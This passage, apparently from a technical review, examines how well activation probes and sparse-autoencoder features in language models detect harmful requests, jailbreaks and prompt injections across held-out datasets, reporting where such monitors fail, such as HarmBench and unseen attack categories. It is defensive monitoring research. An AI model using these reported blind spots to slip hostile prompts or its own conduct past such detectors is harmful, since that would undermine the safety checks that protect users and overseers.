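The results for individual sources vary much more than the averages. This is the accuracy on a selection of held-out sources for Llama-3.1-8B, at a threshold of 0.5:

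| Held-out source | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | instructions hidden in tool output | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| LLMail | instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | direct harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Dolly | benign instructions | 99.6% |
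| Enron | benign company email | 82.6% |

The probe missed more than half of HarmBench even though AdvBench, another set of direct harmful requests, was in its training data. Results also don't carry over between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources. The gaps ranged from 1.2 points on SafeGuard to 25.4 on Jayavibhav, which both mix attacks with ordinary prompts. The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, and one test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points could easily be noise. The gaps of 17 to 25 points on four of the datasets are far too large to be noise.

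These figures don't apply directly to a harmful-request detector, because much of the benchmark consists of prompt injections. A prompt injection is text written to hijack a model, sometimes to make it do something as mild as email a search history to a stranger. Only AdvBench and HarmBench consist entirely of direct harmful requests.

A larger benchmark gives similar results. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained five types of probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, again using Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 in cross-validation, while the five types had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92 under LODO. Fomin is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent replication, but it suggests that the loss isn't specific to one probe design. Fomin tried seven standard fixes in his own paper, and none closed the gap.

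### Holding out a whole category

LODO can still be too easy if another source resembles the held-out one. Fomin merged the small Gandalf dataset into Mosscap because both open with the same system prompt, which contains a secret password. If he had kept them separate, he would have trained on each when testing on the other.

A stricter test is to hold out every source in a category of attack at once. Fomin calls this leave-one-category-out and compares it with LODO on Llama-3.1-8B:

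| Category | Accuracy under LODO | Accuracy with the category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The overall loss is small, at 2.6 points of accuracy and 2.8 of pooled AUROC, but the loss on direct harmful requests, the category that matters most here, is 26.5 points. Fomin attributes this larger loss to AdvBench and HarmBench lying close together in activation space. If the probe's accuracy on HarmBench stayed near 43%, its accuracy on AdvBench must have fallen to about 46%. AdvBench's 90.8% under LODO would then depend heavily on having HarmBench in the training data.

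The one-point loss on jailbreaks may understate the loss on an unseen source. Fomin's jailbreak category has two datasets, but at least two of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and seem to have stayed in training. Removing related sources can also improve accuracy, which rose by 9.9 points on LLMail when the other sources of hidden instructions were removed.

LODO estimates performance on a new dataset of a familiar kind, while holding out a category estimates performance on an unfamiliar kind. A developer who doesn't know which sources were built the same way should run both tests.

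### What a single LODO score can hide

AUROC is undefined for a held-out source with only one class, as is the case for 11 of Fomin's 17 sources. For those he reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, which is the share of prompts flagged if the source is all malicious, or passed if it is all benign. The 42.8% accuracy on HarmBench could therefore result from poor ranking or from a badly placed threshold.

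*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) avoids this by scoring nine sources that contain malicious prompts against a shared pool of benign ones, so an AUROC can be computed for each source. This is a fair test of source shift only if the pool is also absent from training. Sharing a pool also reintroduces the problem of form, so it is better to use benign prompts matched to the malicious ones in form, where they exist.

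Another solution is to pool the scores from all the rounds and compute one AUROC, as Fomin does for his headline figures. But each round trains a different probe, and the probes' scores may not share a scale. Suppose one probe gives every benign prompt in its held-out source 0.1 and every harmful one 0.3, while a second probe gives 0.5 and 0.9 in its own. Both rank their prompts perfectly. But if we pool the scores in equal parts, the first source's harmful prompts score below the second source's benign ones, and the AUROC is only 0.75.

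Pooling can also make a useless detector look good. Suppose two sources are the same size, one 80% harmful and the other 20% harmful, and the probes score every prompt in the first 0.9 and every prompt in the second 0.1. The probes can't separate the classes within either source, so each source's AUROC is 0.5. But the pooled AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, only because one source has more harmful prompts.

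Fomin's pooled AUROC is 0.912, but performance varies widely between sources. Among the six mixed sources, the LODO AUROC runs from 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, to 0.994 on SafeGuard. The published 95% confidence interval for the pooled figure, 0.911 to 0.915, reflects the number of prompts, not the number of sources. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 17 sources, about 16 points, is a better guide to the uncertainty of the result on a new source.

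The average gap also depends on which sources it includes. For the mixed datasets, the gap is 12.5 points without BIPIA and 41.1 with it. Easy benign sources lower the average because accuracy on them is near its ceiling under either test. It is better to report each source separately, along with the mean and the worst result.

### Changing only the benign prompts

The choice of benign prompts can matter as much as the choice of harmful ones. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) changed the benign set while keeping the harmful prompts and the feature fixed.

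Their feature is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. At each token of the prompt, they convert an intermediate layer's vector into next-token probabilities p(v) and compute the entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v). The feature is the share of token-to-token steps at which this entropy moves in a direction fixed in advance for each model (down for Llama and Qwen, up for Gemma).

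The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The main benign prompts came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced these with JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which are close in style and topic to harmful requests. The average AUROCs were:

| Model | UltraChat and WildJailbreak | JailbreakBench |
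|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlap between the two classes and conclude that the feature tracks a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness. But overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to 0.5. Values near 0.35 mean the feature reversed, with benign prompts typically scoring as more harmful than harmful ones. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance, d fell from about 2.2 to −0.6 on Llama. Prompt length might explain part of this, but the study has no length-only baseline.

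Some of JailbreakBench's labels are also debatable. One of its benign prompts asks for an email that requests a user's login credentials, and many developers would want to flag that prompt. Changing the benign set can therefore change what counts as harmful as well as the style of the prompts.

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a very easy comparison, between harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and school maths problems from GSM8K. It used a different kind of entropy, which measures how widely the model's attention is spread over earlier tokens, and the AUROC approached 1.0 at the best layers. Harmful requests also differ from maths problems in topic, vocabulary and form, so this comparison can't show that the feature responds to harm. Dang and colleagues used it to choose which layer their defence should monitor, not to estimate a detector's accuracy, but a layer chosen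 this way may not be the best one for separating harmful requests from similar benign ones.

When a detector compares each new prompt with a stored bank of reference prompts, the choice of reference prompts can also affect what it catches. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors of this kind. On a Mistral model, the share of one jailbreak family that the detector caught ranged from 0% to 100% across random draws, while the overall AUROC changed little. Those draws changed several things at once, but changing only the bank's composition also changed which prompts in a fixed set the detector caught.

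Different detectors struggle with different benign sets. Llorente-Saguer's direction did slightly better against XSTest's alarming but safe prompts than against Alpaca. But in Llorente-Saguer's tests of ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier, ShieldGemma did worst on XSTest, catching only about 15% to 31% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A developer should therefore test each harmful source against routine prompts, safe prompts with the same form as the harmful ones, and safe prompts on sensitive topics, and report the three results separately.

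## Choosing which internal features to consider

Once the sources are assembled, a developer has to choose which kind of feature to score on them: raw coordinates, SAE units, attention-head outputs or fitted directions. SAE units are the easiest to inspect, but in most tests on new sources, probes built on them have done no better, and often worse, than linear probes on the raw activations.

### What selecting a feature means

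The number of candidates varies a great deal. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Candidate | What the developer selects | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinate | one entry of the residual-stream vector | 4,096 per layer |
| SAE unit | one output of a separately trained encoder | 131,072 at layer 27, in the SAE that Fomin used |
| Attention head | one head, whose output is a vector of 128 numbers | 32 per layer, 1,024 in all |
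| Direction | a weight for every coordinate | no limit |

Raw coordinates need no extra training or computation, but harmfulness may not correspond to any single one. Suppose the harmful and benign averages are 3 standard deviations apart, with the difference spread evenly over 4,096 independent coordinates. The averages then differ by only d = 3/√4096 ≈ 0.047 standard deviations on each coordinate, which gives an AUROC of 0.51. Adding up 100 coordinates gives d = 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.63, while the direction that uses them all has d = 3 and an AUROC of 0.98. Real differences are less evenly spread, but a developer who ranks coordinates one at a time can still miss most of the signal. Single coordinates are also hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so Fomin looked for shortcuts among SAE units instead.

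The value of an SAE unit is f(v·h + c), where h is the activation vector, v and c are a direction and a constant learned in training, and f sets small values to zero. In Fomin's SAE, about 47 of the 131,072 units are non-zero on an average token. The training uses no harm labels, so the developer chooses from directions that already exist.

People interpret a unit by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Fomin describes a jailbreak that asks a role-played AI about "synthesizing energetic materials". The two units that added most to the probe's score were labelled "toxic roleplay" and "harmful AI responses", and a unit for chemicals and explosives was also in the top ten. But the third-largest contribution came from a unit labelled "non-English/encoding", although the prompt is in plain English, and two others in the top ten were labelled "garbled characters" and "multilingual".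 A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a unit does what the label suggests.

An attention head gives 128 numbers, so the developer needs a rule for turning them into one, such as projecting them on the difference between the head's average harmful and benign outputs. That rule is fitted to labels, so the developer should refit it in each LODO round. None of the comparisons below includes attention heads. Fomin mentions two 2026 systems that work with attention, AISA and AlignSentinel, but didn't test them. Luo and colleagues found that one detector fell to chance when they encoded both classes of prompt, but it used attention patterns, which aren't the same as head outputs. Anyone who wants to use heads will have to rely on their own tests on held-out sources.

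The developer fits a direction rather than picking it from a list, using either logistic regression or the difference between the class averages. Because a direction has a free weight for every coordinate, it can combine information about harm from across the vector, but it can also pick up any shortcut in the sources.

### Probes on a few SAE units

Researchers had good reason to expect SAE units to hold up better under source shift. If each unit represents a recognisable concept, a probe that uses only a few of them has less room to fit the quirks of a dataset than a probe with 4,096 free weights. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this idea on harmful intent in March 2025.

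They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They wrapped some of the harmful prompts in jailbreaks, and put some alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. For the test they changed the datasets, the jailbreaks and the harmless tasks, which gave them 3,850 prompts from new sources. The results were:

- a linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, on the new sources as well;
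- a single SAE unit couldn't even fit the training data;
- about 20 units together could fit the training data and also worked on new prompts from the same sources, but they did distinctly worse on the new sources.

Gemma's public SAEs hadn't been trained on chat conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data. This extra training closed only about half of the gap.

The number of units wasn't the whole problem. An SAE also has a decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector h from the active units. If the rebuilt vector is ĥ and the error is e = h − ĥ, the score of a raw probe splits into two parts:

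w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

The first part is a weighted sum of the units' values plus a constant. The second part is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on ĥ, with no limit on the number of units, and it still did significantly worse than the raw probe on new sources, so the SAE was probably discarding information about harm. This can easily happen because the SAE is trained to reconstruct the whole vector accurately, and a component can matter for detecting harm while making up very little of that vector.

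The data cleaning before the comparison favoured the raw probes. The team used SAE units to find formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and then removed them. Otherwise, the raw probes might have relied on those differences and done worse on the new sources. SAEs may also be useful for checking training data for shortcuts, even if the final detector doesn't include them. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on this task with simple methods that don't need an SAE.

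### Probes on all the SAE units

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. According to Fomin, the SAE probes did worse in 98% of the settings. They had looked more promising at first, especially in difficult conditions such as scarce data or wrong labels. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about their paper, describes the final results as substantially more negative, with no consistent advantage over good baselines even in those conditions.

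Fomin's results on held-out sources are more mixed:

| Model | Measure under LODO | Raw activations | SAE units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | pooled AUROC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both at layer 27 | accuracy | 82.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, both at layer 50 | accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |

The first row compares raw activations at layer 31 with SAE units at layer 27, but the gap remains in the second row, where both come from the same layer.

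The Llama-3.1-8B gap matters less for a harmful-request detector than it appears to. The average weights sources by size, and two large collections of hidden instructions, BIPIA and LLMail, account for about 7.3 of the 7.8 points in the second row. The SAE probe caught more of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench than the raw probe did (92.9% against 89.0%), but fewer of those in HarmBench (36.2% against 44.8%). Across both, the SAE probe caught about 68% and the raw probe about 70%.

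The pooled AUROC may exaggerate the gap too, because pooling can penalise a method whose scores change scale between rounds. A small neural network on Llama's raw activations had a pooled AUROC of 0.841, almost as low as the SAE probe's, but its accuracy was 80.1%.

On Gemma-3-27B, where the result reversed, the raw probe's accuracy was only 68.3%, but its AUROC was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama. This suggests a badly placed threshold more than a poor ranking. Fomin doesn't report an AUROC for the SAE probe on Gemma, so the SAE probe may have had higher accuracy only because the standard threshold of 0.5 suited it better.

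The clearest result in favour of SAEs comes from *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In tests of Gemma 2 models on jailbreak detection, harmful-prompt screening and toxicity, SAE features reached macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the classes) above 0.8 and generally beat both a probe on raw activations and a word-frequency classifier.

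This contradicts the negative results less than it seems to. Gallifant and colleagues added up each SAE unit's values over all the tokens of a text and recorded whether the total exceeded 1. Their probe on raw activations used only the last token. The SAE features may have done better because they used the whole text, and a fair test would have pooled the raw activations over all tokens too. The main comparison also used cross-validation within each dataset, so it doesn't measure source shift.

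In the same study, classifiers trained on English toxicity data did moderately worse on other languages than classifiers trained on those languages. Some of the signal carried over despite a real change of distribution, but translating toxic sentences changes the data less than switching to a dataset that was built differently.

The studies disagree because they use different numbers of SAE units (from one to all 131,072), pool tokens differently, and don't all test on a new data source. I would trust the comparisons that hold the layer and the tokens fixed and change the data source.

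Those comparisons usually favour raw activations, though by little on direct harmful requests.

### Good units that the selection misses

SAE units can also perform poorly because of how the developer selects them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a Gemma 2 model's activations show that a question can be answered from the information given. They searched an SAE with about 131,000 units for those that best predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions. Then they tested those units on four other kinds of question.

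On SQuAD itself, the best units were about 80% accurate and a linear probe on raw activations about 90%. On the other datasets the results at layer 31 varied widely:

- on equations with known or missing variables, several units and the linear probe did well;
- on IDK, which has questions in the style of SQuAD, a few units matched the linear probe;
- on questions about real or invented celebrities, a few units did well and the linear probe did badly;
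- on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the selected units did badly.

Combining several units raised accuracy on SQuAD but gave no improvement over the best single unit on the other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues searched those datasets directly, they found good units for BoolQ, equations and celebrities at layer 20, where the units chosen on SQuAD had mostly failed. The search on SQuAD alone had missed these units. The good units may differ between datasets, so this doesn't show that any single unit works on all of them. Answerability is also a different task from detecting harm. Still, the result is a reason to score candidates on several sources before dropping SAE units.

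### Training the autoencoder again

A selected SAE unit may not appear in another SAE trained on the same model, because many units differ even when only the random initialization changes.

Researchers compare units by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, from three random starting points. They counted a unit as reproducible if both of the other SAEs had a unit with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, which is an angle of about 45° or less. The share of reproducible units was 64% with 64 active units per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. With 256 active units, most units almost never fired, but only about 16% of the rest were reproducible.

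These shares could be lower in practice, because all the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, had only 30% of their units in common.

The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens' worth of activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired each unit with one reference unit and required both its encoder and its decoder directions to reach a similarity of 0.7. These are the shares of units that passed, for two types of SAE:

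| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Pairs that fell short could have quite different meanings. For example, one unit responded to medical words, while its reference partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. Yet the smaller SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, and their best single unit for a given concept predicted it about as accurately. A developer who retrains an SAE may therefore get a detector of similar quality that uses different units. The old unit numbers, weights and labels won't apply to the new SAE, so the developer has to store the exact SAE along with the detector.

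Training several SAEs to find the reproducible units takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single training run to predict which units would reappear in other runs, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a unit's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Units with closer neighbours reappeared more often. This could help a developer shorten the list of candidates, but a reproducible unit, such as one that detects email headers, can still be a shortcut.

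Changing the language model raises a similar problem. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) took SAEs trained on base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs carried over fairly well, with reconstruction only about 7–9% worse. But of the 64 units that rose most on harmful prompts in the Gemma 2 2B base model, only 5 were also among the top 64 in the chat model. Some of the difference may come from formatting, because only the chat model received its prompts in a chat template.

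### How the reading method changes the harm direction

Fitting a direction doesn't require an SAE, but the result depends on which tokens' activations the developer uses. Llorente-Saguer compared two methods on four instruction-tuned models with about a billion parameters or fewer. One takes each coordinate's highest value across the prompt's tokens (max-pooling), and the other uses only the last token of the prompt in its chat template. At the same layer, the two methods produced harm directions that were 73° apart on average.

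He calls these directions nearly orthogonal, which slightly overstates their separation. The angle between them is 73° (a cosine similarity of about 0.29). In a space with about a thousand dimensions, two random directions are almost always within 6° of a right angle, so this is clear evidence of some overlap.

Each direction also worked on the other type of activation. The max-pooled direction had an average AUROC of 0.990 on max-pooled activations and 0.983 on last-token ones. The last-token direction dropped more, from 0.991 on last-token activations to 0.940 on max-pooled ones. If the spread within each class were the same in every direction, a 73° rotation would reduce d from 3.3 to about 1 and the AUROC to about 0.75. The actual drops were much smaller, so the spread must differ between directions. A direction that captures only part of the gap between the classes can still rank prompts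 well if the prompts within each class vary little along it.

Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new one. The AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 when he read the last token, but changed by at most 0.02 with max-pooling. Because the direction's importance depends so heavily on how the activations are read, neither method can be assumed to recover the model's own representation of harm. Two developers who find different directions may simply have read different tokens, so comparing directions across sources is only meaningful if the layer, the tokens and the prompt format stay the same.

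Directions can also change when a developer fine-tunes the model. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of three model families, the max-pooled direction rotated by 17° to 39°, but the base model's direction still had an AUROC on the tuned model within 0.010 of the tuned model's own direction. In Gemma 3, the direction rotated by 73°. The AUROC of the old direction fell by only 0.057, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 75% to 17.5%. Fitting a new direction restored the AUROC to above 0.969, so the tuned model still contained the information, but the old direction no longer matched it.

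### Layer and token position

The best layer and token depend on what the detector is meant to catch. Fomin tested two positions in Llama-3.1-8B. One is the marker that ends the user's message, and the other is the final token of the chat template, just before the model's reply begins. These are some of the accuracies on held-out sources, using raw activations:

| Held-out source | Layer 19, end of message | Layer 27, end of message | Layer 31, end of message | Layer 31, final token |
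|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 93.5% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| HarmBench | 45.5% | 44.8% | 42.8% | 65.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 80.8% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| BIPIA | 7.4% | 59.9% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| LLMail | 58.4% | 84.0% | 71.4% | 29.1% |
| All 17, weighted by size | 71.6% | 82.3% | 81.8% | 78.9% |

Later layers perform much better on average, mostly because of improvement on BIPIA. For direct harmful requests the layer makes little difference, but moving to the final token at layer 31 raises accuracy on HarmBench by 22 points. The false-positive rate on the five benign sources falls slightly, from about 6.8% to 6.2%, so the gain doesn't come from flagging more of everything. A developer who followed the overall average would choose the end of the message, mainly because of LLMail, and would catch fewer direct requests.

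The final token may do better on these requests because the model is about to reply, so its activations may partly reflect whether it will refuse. If that is why, a probe on that token could be weaker on jailbreaks that prevent a refusal. The higher accuracy on WildJailbreak is mildly reassuring, but Fomin didn't separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

The final token may have a drawback when the detector uses SAE units. At layer 27, moving from the end of the message to the final token raised the mean AUROC on the mixed sources from 0.867 to 0.904, but the share of shortcuts among the top units, judged by coefficient retention, rose from 30% to 46%. Fomin describes this as a trade-off between raw performance and generalisation, but the AUROCs appear to come from held-out sources. If so, the final token also generalised better on average, despite its larger share of shortcuts. That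 average excludes LLMail, which contains only malicious prompts and is the source where the final token did worst with raw activations. The larger share of shortcuts is a good reason to check the results for each source, but not enough to reject the final token.

Evidence from other models doesn't point to one best layer either. Smith and colleagues got their most reliable results at layer 20 of the 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Taking the maximum over all tokens generally worked best for them, and using the end-of-message marker worked about as well. Gallifant and colleagues also found that middle layers were slightly better, though they measured this within datasets rather than across them. For detecting whether a question is answerable, Heindrich and colleagues generally got better transfer at layer 31 than at layer 20.

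The best layer also depends on whether the detector uses max-pooling or the last token. In the Qwen2.5 models that Llorente-Saguer tested, max-pooled directions had AUROCs below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 of 24. But for the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, layer 12 worked best in the instruction-tuned version, with an AUROC of 0.991. A developer who chose a layer using one method and then switched to the other could get a much worse detector.

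Prompt format matters for the same reason. Llorente-Saguer found that, across four instruction-tuned models and at a 1% false-positive rate, a last-token direction caught 69% of harmful prompts in plain text and 91% in the chat template. Developers should therefore collect activations in the format the deployed model will receive, and compare combinations of layer and token on held-out sources instead of choosing each separately.

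## Scoring features source by source

After listing candidate features, a developer measures how well each one separates harmful from benign prompts in every source, then combines those measurements into one score for each feature. The choice of combining rule matters because two reasonable rules can keep different features from the same measurements.

### The procedure

1. In each source, read the feature's value on the harmful prompts and on benign prompts of the same form, always at the same layer and token.
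2. Compute d and its standard error within that source.
3. If the feature is higher on benign prompts in most sources, multiply it by −1. A feature that reliably drops on harmful prompts is as useful as one that reliably rises.
4. Combine the values of d into one score and rank the features by it.

Inside a LODO round, all four steps should use only the training sources.

SAE units are zero on most prompts, so a simpler score, s, is often easier to use than d. It is the share of harmful prompts on which the unit is active minus the share of benign prompts on which it is active. If the detector only checks whether the unit is active, its AUROC is exactly 0.5 + s/2. For example, a unit active on 40% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones has an s of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.675.

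A feature's d also depends on the benign prompts, as the JailbreakBench results of Nikolenko and colleagues showed. When Dang and colleagues replaced school maths problems with harmless instructions, their attention-entropy feature separated AdvBench less well at many layers and HarmBench only weakly. To compare d across sources, a developer should use benign sets that are about equally difficult.

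### Four features, four rankings

Suppose a developer has measured four features in three sources, each with 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts:

| Feature | d in source 1 | d in source 2 | d in source 3 | Mean d | Sources with positive d | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.9 |
| F2 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 of 3 | −1.0 |
| F3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 3 of 3 | 0.4 |
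| F4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 |

F2 is the phrasing feature from the earlier example, which reverses in source 3. F4 works everywhere but much better in source 1. Its drop from 1.8 to 0.5 is about six standard errors, so noise is a very unlikely explanation. These are the rankings:

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 alone | F2 | F4 | F1 | F3 |
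| Mean d | F1 | F4 | F2 | F3 |
| Sign agreement | F1, F3 and F4 tie | | | F2 |
| Smallest d | F1 | F4 | F3 | F2 |

Source 1 alone puts the worst feature first. The mean and the smallest d agree on the top two but disagree on the third, which matters if the developer wants three features. Assume the features are independent with variance 1 within each class, and weight each one by its mean d. Then the third feature has this effect on the detector's AUROC:

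| Features used | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F4 and F2 (mean rule) | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| F1, F4 and F3 (smallest-d rule) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

With only F1 and F4, the AUROC in source 3 would be 0.79. Adding F2 makes it clearly worse, while adding F3 helps slightly.

### What each rule costs

**The mean** uses all the data, so it has less noise than any single d, but one source can dominate it. The full stop at the end of AdvBench prompts separated them from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99, which corresponds to a d of at least 3.3 under the normal formula. If that feature had d = 0 in two other sources, its mean would still be 1.1, and it would rank above F1.

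This problem affects the median less, and the median ranks our four features in the same order as the smallest d. But the median can also hide a reversal, since a feature with d values of 1, 1 and −2 has a median of 1.

**Sign agreement** removes F2 but can't rank the others. A useless feature can also easily pass by luck when there are few sources. It has a one in two chance of a positive d in each source, so about 512 of 4,096 independent useless features will be positive in all three. With ten sources, only about four will be positive in all ten.

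**The smallest d** is the strictest of these rules and protects well against lucky features. With 100 prompts per class, the best of 4,096 useless features will typically reach d ≈ 0.5 in a single source and a mean of about 0.29 over three sources, but a smallest d of only about 0.23. Although F3 looks unimpressive, luck is a poor explanation for it, because roughly ten useless features would reach 0.4 in any given source and almost certainly none would reach it in all three.

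Scoring features by their smallest d is noisy because each score depends on a single measurement. F4 beats F3 by 0.1 under this rule, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.2, so their order could easily change with new prompts. The source with the fewest prompts also often determines the score, because its d is noisier. With 25 prompts per class instead of 100, the standard error of a d of 1 doubles from 0.15 to 0.30.

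The smallest d also falls as the developer adds sources, even if the feature hasn't got worse. If a feature's true d is 1 in every source, then with 100 prompts per class its smallest measured d will average 0.87 over three sources, 0.77 over ten and 0.73 over 17. If its true d also varies between sources with a standard deviation of 0.3, those averages become 0.72, 0.48 and 0.40. A cut-off chosen for three sources will therefore be too strict for 17.

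A unit that responds to requests about explosives may be an excellent feature, but its d will be near zero in a source that contains only hacking requests, so selecting by smallest d or by sign agreement would discard it. To keep such features, the developer can apply either rule within one type of harm at a time, which requires at least two independently built sources for each type.

### A compromise between the mean and the minimum

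Another option is to take the mean and subtract a penalty for variation between sources. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, use this idea on tabular data. They score whole sets of features instead of single ones and look for a low value of

mean loss + λ × variance of the loss across environments

Here the loss measures prediction error, an environment is roughly what we call a source, and λ sets the penalty's size. The method trains a separate simple predictor in each environment and measures its loss on held-out data. The paper reports that this method performs better on shifted data than standard selection methods.

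The equivalent score for a single feature is its mean d minus λ times the variance of d. At λ = 1, the scores are 0.99 for F1, 0.62 for F4, 0.40 for F3 and −1.67 for F2. At λ = 2, F4's score falls to 0.27, below F3's. The two features score equally at λ ≈ 1.6, and we can't tell from these three sources whether λ should be above or below that value.

The penalty also counts unusually good results against a feature. If F4's d fell from 1.8 to 0.6 in source 1 and stayed the same in the other sources, its score at λ = 2 would *rise* from 0.27 to 0.56. The smallest d can't rise when a feature gets worse.

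### The smallest-separation rule in use

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied the smallest-separation rule to a different question: whether a language model recognises a person or thing named in a prompt. They used four types of entity: basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong.

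For every SAE unit in every layer of the Gemma 2 models, one study computed s, the difference between the shares of known and unknown entities on which the unit was active, for each of four entity types. It selected the unit whose lowest s across the four types was highest. To ensure that this unit was specific to entities, the study excluded any unit active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection.

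The best units came from the middle layers and worked on all four types. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the units on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had hoped, the units for unknown entities were more active on these titles and the units for known entities were less active.

This is encouraging, but it's an easier test than changing the source would be. All four types came from Wikidata and used the same kind of prompt template, so only the topic changed. Songs were also one of the four types used to choose the units. For a harmful-request detector, four collections written by different people would be a harder test.

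### Comparing the top lists

Studies of other tasks suggest that few features would survive if we ranked them separately in each source and kept only those near the top of every list. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) picked the 25 SAE units most related to reasoning on each of three benchmarks. The highest Jaccard similarity between any two lists (the number of units on both divided by the number on at least one) was 0.28, which means those two lists shared about 11 of their 25 units.

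*RACE* (2026) ranked neurons separately in three domains, one of them mathematics, and listed the top 1% in each layer for each domain. About 26% of the attention neurons on at least one list were on all three, compared with only 8.5% of the feed-forward neurons.

A feature that is missing from one source's list isn't necessarily a shortcut, though. If two features carry nearly the same information, one may rank highly in the first source and the other in the second. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found something similar with probes that detect false answers in Gemma 3 4B. Probes fitted separately on three question sets, with a penalty that leaves most weights at zero, used partly different neurons, but each still had some success on the other sets.

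The same study gives a good reason not to rank features by one source. The probe trained on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, had an AUROC of 0.969 on new questions from that set but only 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two sets. The probe trained on NQ-Open, a set of general questions, scored higher on BioASQ (0.809) than on its own set (0.702). Differences in difficulty between the sets may explain some of this, but a probe's score on its own set was clearly a poor guide to its scores on the others.

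### Simpler filters

Some researchers use a yes-or-no filter instead of a score. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for meaningful units in SAEs of up to about 34 million units, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The most active units on a single prompt often reflected its syntax or punctuation, so they kept only units that were active on every prompt in a set about one concept. Often they also required the units to be inactive on a set of negative prompts. For example, when looking for units that respond to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they excluded units active on a picture of Taylor Swift.

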